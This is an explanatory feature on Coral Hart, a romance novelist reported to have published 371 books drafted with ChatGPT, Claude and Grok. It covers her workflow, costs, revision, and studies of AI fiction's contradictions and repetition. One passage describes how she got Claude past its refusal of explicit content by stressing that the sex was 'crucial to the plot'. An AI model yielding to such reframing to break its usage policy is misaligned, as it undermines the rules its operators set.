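# Coral Hart, the South African writer who published 371 books with AI

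## Who Coral Hart is and what was reported

Coral Hart is the pseudonym of a South African romance novelist in her forties who lives in Cape Town. She drafts her books with language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. On 23 October 2026, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that she had published 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances. She self-publishes them under various other pen names.

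AFP's story is based on an interview with Hart in Cape Town. Thomas Urbain, who wrote it, identifies her sales total as her own estimate but gives the figure of 371 books without saying who counted them. AFP sells its copy to other newsrooms, so within two days the same text had run under the headline *370 books in 20 months* (2026) at eNCA, a South African television news channel, in The Straits Times of Singapore, in the Arab daily Asharq Al-Awsat and in South Africa's Daily Dispatch. Most of the headlines a search turns up for that week trace back to this interview.

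Москва 24's Russian news item *Писательница из ЮАР выпустила 371 книгу с помощью ИИ* ("Writer from South Africa released 371 books with the help of AI", 2026) attributes the figure to Eyewitness News (EWN), a South African newsroom, rather than to AFP. The figure probably still comes from AFP and not from a separate local count, since the Russian item came out on the same day as AFP's story and gives the same total and starting month. EWN was most likely running AFP's copy, as eNCA did, though this is unconfirmed.

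### Her career before AI

The fullest account of Hart's earlier work is Alexandra Alter's New York Times article of 8 February 2026, "The New Fabio Is Claude", which is partly reproduced in a blog post, *A.I. Use Case* (2026). Fabio was a model who appeared on many romance covers in the 1980s and 1990s. Harlequin and Mills & Boon, sister companies and the best-known publishers of series romance, had both published Hart. Working alone, she put out 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names, and she also ghostwrote books for other people. "Coral Hart" was an early pen name that she had retired and now uses to teach others to write with AI. She asked the Times not to print her legal name because she still uses it for some publishing and coaching work.

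Hart has appeared on *Brave New Bookshelf*, a podcast about AI for authors. The book distributor PublishDrive hosts the show notes on its site. Its *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 49* describes her as an author, editor, cover designer and mentor who has worked with publishing houses and independently. *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64* adds that she has won awards, which it doesn't name, and once held a leadership role in the Romance Writers of Southern Africa.

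AFP gives two figures for the length of Hart's career, and they can both be right. Urbain writes that she had worked in publishing for 14 years before she started with AI, and he later quotes her saying that nobody had asked about her creative process "for the last 16 years". Adding the 20 months since February 2025 to the 14 years gives a little under 16, which puts her start around 2011. The podcast episode, which predates the Times article, gives 15 years, which is consistent with that date.

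The number of books she wrote by hand is less certain. AFP reports "several dozen", while Hart told the podcast 90. At her stated pace of 10 to 12 a year, 90 books would take eight or nine years, which is plausible for someone who began around 2011 and got faster as she learned the trade. "Several dozen" could mean as many as 90, or Urbain may have left out the ghostwriting. Fourteen years at her stated pace would have produced about 150 books, so she can't have kept it up throughout unless most of the rest were published under other people's names.

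Outsiders can check little of this because Hart keeps her legal name private and has not published a list of her titles under all her pen names. The best support is the Times article, in which Alter states the Harlequin and Mills & Boon connection as fact, without attributing it to Hart. Alter also probably knew Hart's legal name, since reporters who agree to withhold a name normally know it.

Hart also has a business that benefits from large numbers. Her coaching company, Plot Prose, teaches authors to produce novels with AI, and AFP reported that she was about to launch a program for them called Authorythm. Reports differ on how many people she has taught. She told Alter in February that it was more than 1,600, but in October eNCA and the other outlets carrying AFP's story said "several hundred". The figures could differ because they count courses, memberships and one-off classes differently,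 but a drop of half or more in eight months is a reason to treat her other round numbers with some care.

### How the story grew

The podcast covered Hart first. In the earlier episode, she said she had challenged herself to earn six figures in a year from AI-assisted pen names without paying for advertising, and that she had spent three months trying out tools. Her listeners were mostly other authors, many of them already curious about AI.

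Alter's article brought the story to a general audience. It reported that Hart had produced more than 200 romance novels in 2025, ranging from dark mafia romance to sweet stories for teenagers, and had self-published them all on Amazon. While Alter and Hart talked over Zoom, Alter observed a program Hart was running generate a complete novel. That detail spread the most widely, and a week later it was the basis for the headline of Newser's *With AI, Romance Novelist's Books Are Done in 45 Minutes* (2026).

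Hart went back on the podcast to object to the article. She said the pen name it mentioned belonged to an experiment in which she published books with minimal editing to find out how much readers would put up with, and that the Times had missed her larger, more careful practice. That may well be true of one pen name, but it does not explain the 21 pen names and 200-odd novels in Alter's account.

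AFP reported in October that the total had reached 371 books. Hart, who writes under a pseudonym, let an AFP photographer take her portrait for the story at the Cape Town public library. Few authors who use AI would do this, given the abuse and death threats she says she has received.

The Guardian followed on 14 November with an interview, "It's like the wild west", which added that she tells other authors not to disclose that they use AI. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, summarises the interview and gives her output as 370 novels under 21 pen names. Neither figure appears to be new. The 21 pen names go back to the Times article in February. If Hart had kept to her average, she would have added about 13 books in the three weeks after AFP's story, so a new count in mid-November should have been above 380. AFP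 also described the 371 books more loosely, as "titles", "many of them romance", rather than as novels.

### The tools and the shop

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next token (a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. To write, the model starts from a prompt, the instructions and material a user supplies, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A novel of 50,000 words takes around 67,000 rounds of this. If the book that Alter saw finished in about 45 minutes was that long, the program produced some 25 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for current systems,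 so the demonstration is technically plausible.

Hart uses ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, and Grok from Elon Musk's AI company. Each has its own strengths, and she divides the work among them.

Writing quickly is of little use to an author whose publisher takes one or two books a year. A traditional publisher chooses among manuscripts, edits the ones it buys, pays the author an advance and commonly needs a year or more to get a book into shops. Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, has none of those stages. The author uploads a file and a cover, writes the sales description, picks categories and sets a price, and Amazon usually puts the book on sale within about three days. Amazon sells both e-books and paperbacks, printing the paperbacks as customers order them so that nobody pays for a print run, and the author receives a share of each sale. Before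 language models, the main limit on a self-published author's output was how fast they could write.

Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, pay a flat monthly fee and borrow as many of the included books as they like. Amazon divides a monthly pool of money among authors according to how many pages subscribers read. An author who enrols an e-book agrees not to sell the digital edition anywhere else while it is in the program. Because subscribers pay nothing extra for another book, they risk little by trying an unfamiliar author. An author with many titles gives satisfied readers more to read next, and still earns something from a book that only a few hundred people open.

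### Why romance

This system suits romance readers. Alter describes them as voracious and the genre's writers as prolific, and credits that combination for romance's early adoption of self-publishing, subscription services, and online serials. Romance is also a big market. Circana BookScan, which tracks book sales, puts it at more than 20 percent of adult fiction sold in print in the United States. Its sales have kept growing while those of adult fiction as a whole have stalled.

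The conventions of romance also make it easier to write with AI. Readers expect a guaranteed happy ending (HEA, for "happily ever after"), and many novels are built on a stock situation advertised on the cover or in the sales description. Alter's article, as excerpted in RightsTech's *The New Fabio Is Claude* (2026), gives the examples of enemies-to-lovers, where the couple begin by loathing each other, and forced proximity, where a snowstorm or a shared office keeps them together. An author can describe such a premise in a line or two of a prompt. The model then has a fixed ending and thousands of published examples of how to reach it, which makes the task much easier than writing a mystery whose clues all have to hold up on a second reading.

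The conventions of the genre make a romance easy to outline and quick to fill in, but the slow build is about as hard to write as it was before. Readers who know how the book will end are reading for that build, and Hart told Alter that chatbots were bad at it, skipping straight to the obvious climax when asked for a love scene.

### How fast 371 books is

Publishing 371 books in the 629 days from 1 February 2025 to 23 October 2026 works out to one every 1.7 days, or a little over four a week. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, gives a figure of 1.75 days, apparently because he counted the days to mid-November but used October's total.

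This is about 215 books a year, roughly 18 to 22 times the 10 to 12 that Hart managed on her own. The typing alone would rule out that pace for an unaided writer. If the books average 50,000 words, a common length for series romance (Hart's may be shorter or longer), the 371 books total about 18.5 million words, or 29,000 for every day of the period. A typist working at 60 words a minute would need eight hours a day to copy that out, not counting any time to compose it.

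Hart's publishing pace seems to have hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The Times reported that she published just over 200 books in the last eleven months of 2025, or one every 1.7 days. That leaves at most about 170 of the 371 for 2026 up to the AFP interview, again one every 1.7 days. This is odd, because she told AFP that she began by coaxing the models through one paragraph at a time and can now draft a whole book in a single run. If drafting got that much faster and output stayed level, something else must be limiting her pace, perhaps editing, covers, marketing or the number of new books her readers will take. One of the two totals could also be wrong. AFP also mentions that she spent three months learning the models and building a system. If those months fell after February 2025, she produced the 2025 books in about eight months and has slowed down since.

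Other novelists have written remarkably fast. In its coverage of the Times story, Futurism cited Philip K. Dick and Stephen King, and remarked that quantity once filled people with awe but now makes them suspicious. A closer comparison in romance is Barbara Cartland, the English novelist who died in 2000 and who dictated her books to secretaries. She is commonly credited with 723 books over more than seventy years, including 23 in her fastest year. On AFP's total, Hart reached half of Cartland's lifetime output in under 21 months, at about nine times the pace of Cartland's best year. Cartland's figures don't come from an audited bibliography, but the comparison would hold even if they were considerably wrong.

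## Planning and drafting a novel with several AI models

Hart chooses her target readers before she has a story. She then settles on a concept, a style, character details and a chapter outline. The language models start drafting only after that.

### Choosing a readership

Hart tailors the vast majority of her titles to particular groups of readers, according to AFP's interview in The Straits Times. *女作家借AI，20个月出版371本书，年入千万* ("Woman writer publishes 371 books in 20 months with AI, earns ten million a year"), by the Chinese business commentator 孤独大脑 (2026), describes the system she built to find these readers. It goes through discussions on BookTok, the part of TikTok where people recommend books, and compares what readers want with what is already on sale. Hart looks for a narrow subject that many readers talk about and few books cover.

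孤独大脑 lists TropeSmith, which does market research for romance authors, as one of the seven business brands on Hart's website. That article is the only source for the connection, but the service does the same job, and Tropesmith's *The method* explains the steps. Each month the service scrapes Amazon's bestseller lists and sorts the books by trope, the trade's word for a stock situation. It also searches Reddit threads, Goodreads reviews and BookTok captions for readers describing the book they wish they could find. It counts a trope as a gap if readers keep requesting it but few bestsellers use it. Finally, it collects the names readers give their Goodreads shelves, so that an author can use the same words in the sales description.

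The sample report in Tropesmith's *The romance market is talking* is for a novel about a billionaire. It ranks five tropes and marks one, a hero who shows his love by doing practical things for the heroine, as popular and undersupplied. It also recommends borrowing the structure of Tessa Bailey's *It Happened One Summer*. The page gives large totals for the reviews and threads processed, but still has a placeholder where an author's testimonial should go, so the totals may be placeholders too.

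When hundreds of authors read about a gap in the market in the same $15 report, the gap won't stay open for long. Fast drafting helps most in this situation. An author who needs six months to write a book has to guess what readers will want by then, while Hart can have a book on sale within days.

### Why the outline comes first

Hart told AFP that anyone who simply asks ChatGPT or Claude to write a book will get a "flaming dumpster fire of trash", because the model has nothing to work with.

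If the whole prompt is "write me a romance novel", the model has to choose the couple's names and jobs, a town, a reason they can't be together and a reason they can in the end. It also has to choose a narrator, a tense, a level of sexual detail and a rough length. For each of these, it picks something close to the most common choice in its training text. Any one of those choices may be harmless, but together they make a book that resembles what everybody else gets from the same request.

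The model also makes these choices as it writes, working from beginning to end. Without a plan, it may start the book with no settled reason for the couple to break up in chapter 20, and it can't plant a clue to a secret it hasn't yet invented. The next 49,000 words then have to fit whatever it improvised in chapter 1.

In the novel that Alter watched Hart's program generate, a rancher falls in love with a woman from the city who is trying to escape her past. That premise leaves most of the plot open. An outline, to invent an example, might specify that she is hiding from a former business partner whom she reported for fraud, that the rancher has borrowed money from the same man, and that she finds out about the loan in chapter 18. The entry for chapter 9 might have a storm strand the couple in a cabin, where they almost kiss and she pulls away. Entries like this also partly counter the models'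 tendency to rush to the love scene, because they set how far the couple may get in each chapter.

Hart's plans seem to have become more detailed over time. The notes on PublishDrive's site for her first podcast appearance call her outlines "minimalist". By February 2026 her company was selling kits of ready-made outlines with scene beats "AI-writer optimized" for fast drafting, as Gita Jackson reported in Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable*. A scene beat is a short statement of one thing that has to happen in a scene. Dana Sacco, who has also published more than 200 books with AI, has likewise built a business on preparation. She supplies other writers with what she calls a codex to help them get started, according to PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 65*. In AI writing tools, a codex is usually a reference file of characters, places and background facts.

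More detail doesn't always help, because a model can overemphasize what it is given. Sonia Rompoti, a psychologist in Athens who also writes romances with AI, wanted a plus-size heroine. The program kept mentioning the heroine's weight and had a chair groan when she sat down. Rompoti rewrote some of those scenes herself, according to The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market*.

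The other reason to outline first is to save revision work. A change to the outline takes a minute, while the same change in a finished draft affects every chapter that depended on the old version. 孤独大脑 gives this as a principle of Hart's method.

It is unclear how much of the outline is Hart's own work. AFP reported that she defines the concept, the characters and the chapters. According to PublishDrive's summary of the podcast she appeared on after the Times article, she argued that AI can't replace an author who understands pacing and reader psychology, and that different stories need different structures. But 孤独大脑 says Claude builds the book's structure, and Hart herself praises Claude for story structure. At more than four books a week, she would have to finish a full outline every day and a half or so, alongside her other work. Most likely she chooses the premise and the main plot turns,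 a model expands them into chapters, and she corrects the result. Seeing one of her outlines would settle the question, but no reporter has published one.

### How much planning helps

Hart has a financial reason to stress planning because her company sells planning materials. Researchers without that incentive have also found planning important, though in shorter stories.

*Re3* (Kevin Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for writing stories of more than 2,000 words. A language model first turned a premise into a plan with a setting, characters and an outline. The system then wrote the story one passage at a time, adding the relevant parts of the plan and the current state of the story to each prompt. It generated several versions of each passage, kept the one that fitted best and corrected factual errors. Human judges compared the results with stories of similar length that the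 same model had written directly. They judged the plot coherent in 14 percentage points more of the system's stories, and found that 20 points more stuck to the premise.

Those gains come from the whole procedure, including the selection and the corrections. *DOC* (2023), a follow-up by Yang and colleagues, gives better evidence that the outline itself helps. It broke each point of the outline into smaller points, with a setting and characters for each, and steered the draft to follow them. Judges rated its stories 22.5 percentage points higher than those from *Re3* for plot coherence and 20.7 points higher for interest. This supports Hart's move from minimal outlines to scene beats.

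More recent work has tried to improve the model's planning. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata (2025) trained a model to reason out a plan for the next chapter of an existing book. The model earned a reward when its plan helped a second model predict the chapter the human author wrote. Judges preferred the chapters written from these plans on almost every measure, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy. Other researchers have the model check its own plan for contradictions and weak twists before it writes any prose.

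None of this measures the effect on a 50,000-word romance, so the direction of the effect is fairly safe to assume, but its size for books like Hart's is a guess. Planning could matter more at that length because there is far more to keep consistent. It could also matter less than it did in 2022 because many current models plan before they answer.

### Dividing the work among the models

Hart's opinions of the models have changed within a year, so each opinion needs a date. The earliest come from her first podcast appearance, which was in late 2025 according to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*. Those from February 2026 come from the Times interview, as summarised in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*, and those from October come from AFP.

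| Date | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Her tool for drafting | Her tool for brainstorming | No verdict |
| February 2026 | The most elegant prose, terrible at sexy banter | No verdict | Graphic sex scenes, but "rushed and mechanical" |
| October 2026 | Good story structure, "terrible at sex drives" | Good dialogue, "terrible at prose" | "Completely unhinged", but good at "spicy scenes" |

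Hart's view of Claude barely changed, but her description of Grok went from mechanical to good. The model may have improved, Hart may have learned to prompt it better, or she may have been speaking loosely to one of the reporters. She did tell AFP that the models' prose, syntax and sentence structure had all improved since 2025.

These are one user's impressions, and she probably gives each model different work. A fairer test would give them all the same task. Writer's Digest's *Is AI an Effective Outlining Tool for Writers?* did this by asking Claude and ChatGPT to outline the same story. Still, Hart has generated more fiction with these models than almost anyone else who discusses them publicly, and she has a commercial reason to notice which one leaves her less editing to do.

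孤独大脑 presents her remarks to AFP as a production line in which Claude builds the structure, ChatGPT writes the dialogue and Grok writes the intimate scenes. This account is probably too simple, because dialogue and prose alternate line by line in a novel, and joining them would take a lot of work if separate models wrote them. Assigning whole scenes is much easier. A program can send an outline to Claude, pass the scenes marked as explicit to Grok, and put the text back in order.

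### Why some models balk at sex scenes

Explicit scenes need a separate model partly because of AI companies' rules. Companies that offer language models publish policies on what customers may do with them, and train the models to follow those policies by rewarding answers that decline forbidden requests. Some companies also run a separate filter on requests and answers. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy barred customers from using Claude to create sexually explicit content. xAI has marketed Grok as a less restricted alternative.

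A model's trained refusals depend on the wording and context of a request rather than a fixed list of banned words, so it may write a sex scene on one attempt and refuse on the next. It may also write the scene but leave out the sex. According to The Decoder, Hart said in February that she got around this with Claude by giving it very specific instructions and a list of kinks, and by stressing that the sex was "crucial to the plot". This can work because it makes the request look more like a novelist's and less like a demand for pornography. The policy still applies when the model complies, and an author who relies on this method risks losing her account.

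Refusals cause more trouble when drafting is automated. An author working by hand can reword a refused request, but an unattended program may stop, or insert the refusal message into the manuscript and continue. That alone would be a good reason to use a model that rarely refuses for scenes likely to trigger refusals.

Models that allow explicit scenes don't necessarily write them well. In February, Hart complained that Grok and NovelAI, a service built for fiction, produced graphic scenes without emotional nuance. Rompoti complained that AI explains "in a biological way, what goes where" and leaves out the feelings.

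### From one paragraph to a whole book

Hart told AFP that when she still drafted one paragraph at a time, each paragraph usually took two or three prompts. By October 2026 she was drafting whole books "in one sequence".

Hart can't have used the paragraph method for long. At about 100 words per paragraph, a 50,000-word novel has 500 paragraphs and needs 1,000 to 1,500 prompts. At a minute per prompt, that is 17 to 25 hours of work. To publish a book every 1.7 days this way, she would have had to spend 10 to 15 hours a day on prompting alone. According to the notes for her late-2025 podcast appearance, she was by then outlining a series and drafting several books in a single week. She must have moved to larger units early in 2025, which helps explain why her publishing pace looks the same in both years.

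A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, including the prompt and everything it has written so far, and its output limit caps how much it can return in one answer. In early February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a context window of 200,000 tokens, enough for two or three romances, but it could return only 8,192 tokens at a time, or about 6,000 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released later that month, raised the output limit to 64,000 tokens, with 128,000 in a test version. In August 2025, Anthropic began offering a context window of a million tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.

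Even the older model could return two or three chapters in one answer, but Hart worked by the paragraph, probably because longer passages drifted from what she wanted or because she hadn't yet learned to write a prompt that would keep them coherent. Better models and her own three months of practice probably both helped with this.

A long context window lets an author keep the whole plan of a novel available to the model. Kindlepreneur, a website about self-publishing, advises authors to upload the outline, character notes, sample chapters and a style guide. It says that with more context, Claude can use past chapters while working on the next. It also suggests having Claude summarise the book into a story bible, a file of established facts about the characters and the plot.

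Hart's own program is proprietary, but other programs that do the same job can be inspected. One of them, Novel Engine, has a function called Auto-Draft. After one click, it takes the outline of the next scenes, has the model draft the chapter, updates the story bible and repeats these steps for each following chapter until the book is complete. This is a chain of prompts, in which the program writes each prompt from the results of earlier ones, so the author no longer has to type them. The tool's download page, *A downloadable WritingIDE for Windows, macOS, and Linux*, lists 14 phases from pitch to publication, and the program waits for the author to confirm each phase before starting the next.

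"One sequence" probably means a chain like this rather than a single enormous answer, since a chain allows for several models and for Hart's scene beats. She is also extending the method to whole series. *Building an AI Operating System for Authors with Coral Hart and Phil* (Pajonas and Favorite, 2026) introduced the software she is developing with a programmer as a way to draft five books in a row.

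An instructor at the Future Fiction Academy, which sells courses on writing with AI, reports similar results. According to the instructor's notes, Claude extended a 16,000-word manuscript to 72,000 words, compiled a story bible and marked the passages that needed editing. The account isn't neutral, because the academy has a commercial interest in such results, but nothing in it is technically surprising.

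### What the 45 minutes covered

Alter's observation of the program is the only independent evidence of how fast Hart drafts. In the passage that Newser quotes, the program took Hart's prompts and an outline and produced a full novel. The 45 minutes this took therefore do not include planning or editing.

Later accounts dropped those limits. In Indie Author Magazine (2026), Hart "completed an entire novel" during the interview. By October, *371 роман за 20 месяцев* ("371 novels in 20 months"; Николаев, 2026) was quoting a radio report that a new novel takes her and the AI only 45 minutes. In the Times, Hart herself asked who would win if she could generate a book in a day and another writer needed six months. A day per book fits her publishing record far better than 45 minutes does. None of these accounts gives the length of the novel that Alter saw or describes how it read.

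If each of the 371 drafts took 45 minutes, the program would have run for 278 hours, less than two percent of the 20 months.

### What the text costs

The models' text also costs very little. A 50,000-word romance, the longest draft that Hart's ghostwriting service offers according to 孤独大脑, comes to about 67,000 tokens. Companies charge by the token when a program calls a model directly, and they charge more for the text that comes out than for the text that goes in. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from September 2025, was $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out. At the output price, the novel's text would cost about $1.

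The input costs more in total than the output. Suppose the book has 25 chapters, and for each one the program sends the model a 5,000-token outline and all the chapters so far. The prompts then add up to about 930,000 tokens, or $2.80, because they repeat earlier chapters, and chapter 1 appears in 24 of them. The first draft costs about $3.80 including output. If each of three full rewrites costs as much as the first draft, the total is about $15. Hidden reasoning would raise this, since companies bill for it as output, and their discounts on repeated input would lower it.

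Newer and stronger models can cost more, but even at five times these rates, a book with three rewrites would cost less than $80. At the original rates, the text of all 371 books, including rewrites, would cost about $5,600.

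## Revising the draft and removing signs of AI

Hart told AFP, in an interview carried by The Straits Times, that the first draft of a book is generally not good, and she described three rounds of revision. First, a language model does a developmental edit, which revises plot, structure and characters rather than wording. She then runs the book through AI again to fix continuity errors, "flat middles", unfinished character arcs, dropped plot threads and "people whose eye colour has changed". Last, a human proofreader removes any remaining AI tells (habits of style that suggest a language model wrote the text) and does some rewriting. After that, she said, "it's usually ready to go".

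Her earlier accounts were different. In late 2025, according to PublishDrive's podcast notes, she used Marlowe, a program that writes automated reports on manuscripts, for developmental editing and ProWritingAid, a grammar and style checker, for line editing. She then refined the voice, style and depth herself. According to PublishDrive's summary of her return to the podcast after the Times article, she argued that deep editing with AI often creates more problems than it solves, especially when it strips out the author's voice. That is hard to reconcile with the process she described to AFP eight months later, in which AI did two of the three rounds and the only person she mentioned at the end was a proofreader. She may have changed her mind as models improved, or she may treat some pen names more carefully than others. Some of the 371 books probably never went through all three rounds, including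 those from her experiment with minimal editing.

### Flat middles and dropped threads

IBPA, an American association of independent publishers, describes developmental editing as analysing a manuscript's structure, pacing, plot, characters and theme and suggesting changes. A human author may spend weeks or months making those changes. Hart publishes about four books a week, so a model most likely makes them too. A program can send the model the whole draft, prompt it to list problems and then prompt it to rewrite the affected chapters.

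A flat middle is a particular problem in romance, where the author has to keep the couple apart for half a book after the reader knows they belong together. Models tend to resolve a conflict almost as soon as they introduce it. In the invented rancher novel from the previous section, the heroine might discover the loan, confront the rancher and forgive him within a single chapter, leaving no conflict for the next five.

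*Echoes in AI* (2025), a study of stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, measured something close to this. It scored each part of a plot by how rarely it recurred when a model continued the same story again. In human stories, the score often stayed high after a peak. In the models' stories, it was seven to nine times as likely to drop straight after a peak, meaning that a predictable event immediately followed an unusual one. The researchers link this to overly fast pacing. Both models are now old, but Hart was still complaining about rushed love scenes in February 2026.

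The model drops plot threads for a different reason. Suppose it adds a locked drawer in chapter 4 that isn't in the outline. When the program requests chapter 20, the outline entry doesn't mention the drawer, so the model is unlikely to return to it. Character arcs can fail in a similar way. If the outline says the heroine learns to trust people, the model can follow it by simply having her say that she does.

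Unresolved plot threads are harder to find than contradictions because no single sentence is wrong. An editor has to list every question the book raises and check whether it is answered. A model can make this list in seconds, but it may include questions no reader cares about, such as the name of a neighbour's dog.

It makes sense to do this work before checking continuity, because every rewritten chapter can introduce new contradictions.

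### Why eye colours change

Suppose the heroine, Nora, has grey eyes in chapter 2, but in chapter 15 the rancher looks into "her warm brown eyes". Several colours were plausible there. The model may have had access to chapter 2, but one word from 25,000 words earlier had to outweigh all the romances in its training text where warm eyes are brown.

A character sheet is the part of a story bible that covers the characters. Nora's entry might list grey eyes, age 31, a scar on her left wrist and a fear of horses. The program adds the sheet to the prompt for every chapter, which makes the model more likely to describe her eyes as grey. During revision, the model can list every description of Nora's eyes by chapter and compare it with the sheet. This reveals the mismatch in chapter 15, which the writer can fix by changing one word.

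The sheet protects only the facts it lists. If it doesn't give the colour of the rancher's truck, that colour may still change. For facts that are supposed to change, the sheet also has to record when they do. Nora finds out about the loan in chapter 18, so her entry has to include that chapter, or she may mention the loan in chapter 12. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system that automates this tracking. Because even strong models become inconsistent in long stories, the system keeps a memory of the story, checks new text and repairs errors during writing.

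### How often models contradict themselves

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. It tested a range of models on 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automated checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini then looked for pairs of contradictory passages and had to quote both. The table shows the results for models from the three companies Hart uses. The last column applies each model's error rate to a 50,000-word novel.

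| Model | Average story length in words | Errors found per 10,000 words | Errors at that rate in 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.67 | 3.4 |

In a separate test with 1,000 planted contradictions, the checker found 55 percent, and 88 percent of the passages it flagged were real errors. Correcting for missed errors and false alarms raises Claude's figure to about four contradictions per novel. If all 371 of Hart's first drafts had that rate, they would have contained around 1,500 contradictions.

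That total is only a rough guide. Li and colleagues found that errors grew roughly in line with length, but the stories they tested were much shorter than novels. Most models also made fewer errors when the prompt supplied more of the story than when it gave only a minimal premise, so Hart's outlines should help. Newer models have probably improved as well. Even so, readers can notice a few errors per draft, and a careful revision can catch most of them.

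The most common errors included mistakes in the timeline and in factual details such as appearance, names and numbers. Contradictions tended to appear around the middle of a story. For most of the types the researchers traced, they were on average 23 to 31 percent of the story's length away from the original fact. In a 50,000-word novel, that would be at least 11,000 words, or five or six chapters of ordinary length. An editor who checks each chapter only against the one before it would miss most of these contradictions.

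The researchers also measured how uncertain two open Qwen models were as they wrote, using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Entropy in passages with errors was 12 percent higher than in the text as a whole for one model and 19 percent higher for the other. This fits the eye-colour example, where the model can choose from several reasonable words but only one agrees with chapter 2.

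### Repeated phrases and names

Most signs of AI are ordinary expressions that models use far too often. The phrase "shimmer of light" is harmless once, but it suggests AI when it appears in book after book.

*Antislop* (2025) measured this by comparing models' creative writing with human text. For each model, it collected the 120 most overused words and the 40 most overused two-word and three-word phrases. An expression counted only if it appeared in answers to at least three different prompts, which excluded a character's name from a single story. The lists for different models overlapped heavily, so switching from Claude to ChatGPT for a scene will remove some tells but leave many others.

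Repeated character names are the easiest sign of AI to count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined 44,782 short stories that 20 models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to use five given pictograms in order. Without special instructions, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. The most widespread names were Elara, Elias and Leo. At that rate, if a model named both leads in 371 romances, roughly 150 of the 742 leads would have the same name.

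The study tested small and mid-sized models but not Claude or Grok, so the exact share may not apply to Hart's books. She also decides the details of her characters before drafting, probably including the leads' names, so the problem is more likely to affect the names of minor characters.

The repetition comes partly from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer what is familiar. This makes the model even more likely to make its most typical choices. Stories in the training data can also cause repetition directly. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

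Asking a model to avoid clichéd names did not help. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was small enough to be due to chance. Banning each model's 20 most common names worked better, cutting the top name's share to 8 percent, but models began repeating other names, and Google's Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. The ban also led models to use more invented names. In English, the share of names that appear in official American records fell from 52 to 20 percent.

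A method that counted how often the model had used each name worked much better. The model wrote each story with placeholders instead of names and then proposed five sets of names. A program chose among them, avoiding the names used most often. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell by 95 percent. The method more than tripled the number of tokens per story, but the stories were only a few hundred words long. In a whole novel, an extra request for names would add very little to the total.

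Readers may hardly notice the difference within a single story. Three people who compared pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen showed no statistically significant preference for the more varied ones. An editor who sees one manuscript at a time would also struggle to notice, because a heroine called Elara stands out only when other books have one too. For an author with hundreds of titles, a running list of used names and phrases is probably more useful than another read through each book.

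### Plots that resemble each other

Plots repeat as well. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people wrote from prompts posted on a Reddit forum. Human judges and three automatic methods consistently rated the models' stories as more similar to one another than the human stories were. The strongest models converged on a generic story that could pass for the work of one person, but as a group they lacked the variety of many human authors.

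Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, did not fix the problem, because changing a few words does not change the plot. Telling the models what to avoid did not fix it either.

Using several models doesn't guarantee variety either. *Echoes in AI* found that plot elements from LLaMA-3's stories also appeared in GPT-4's continuations, but the models rarely reproduced the human plots. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models each continued the same novel opening five times, and their plots were highly similar. The paper describes a common pattern in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

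Romance readers accept a good deal of similarity between books because they expect stock situations and a happy ending. Similarity matters more when the details also repeat, such as when three books under the same pen name each have a snowed-in couple with one bed, a broken generator and a confession at dawn.

Revising each book separately can do little about such similarity. A developmental edit by AI might make it worse, since the model may replace an odd but memorable scene with a more typical one. Hart's complaint that AI editing strips out an author's voice is consistent with this, though none of these studies tested it. The outline is the best place to prevent repetition, because the author can choose an unusual reason for the couple to break up and check that she hasn't used it before.

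### Whether a proofreader can keep up

Hart's human check is possible in principle, since one person could read all 371 books in little more than a third of their working time. At 250 words a minute, a 50,000-word book takes 3.3 hours to read once, so 371 books of that length take about 1,240 hours. A full-time job of 40 hours a week comes to around 3,600 hours over the period, before subtracting holidays.

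The remaining time would allow about six hours of corrections per book. If the proofreader rewrites 500 words an hour, six hours covers 3,000 words, or 6 percent of the text. That is enough to fix some awkward paragraphs but not to restructure a weak middle section.

However, 250 words a minute is a reading speed, and proofreading is slower. At perhaps 3,000 words an hour, one pass through a book would take almost 17 hours, and all 371 would keep nearly two people busy full-time. AFP doesn't say whether Hart employs one proofreader or several. The book length is also an assumption. If her books average 30,000 words, reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take only about 740 hours.

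A proofreader who reads every word may still miss many errors. Li and colleagues paid two professional web novelists to look for the 1,000 errors planted across 200 stories in their checker test. The novelists found 17.1 percent of them according to the paper's text, or an average of 13.9 percent according to its table. They did worst on factual details such as eye colour, where they found about 7 percent of the errors. The automated checker found more than 60 percent of those.

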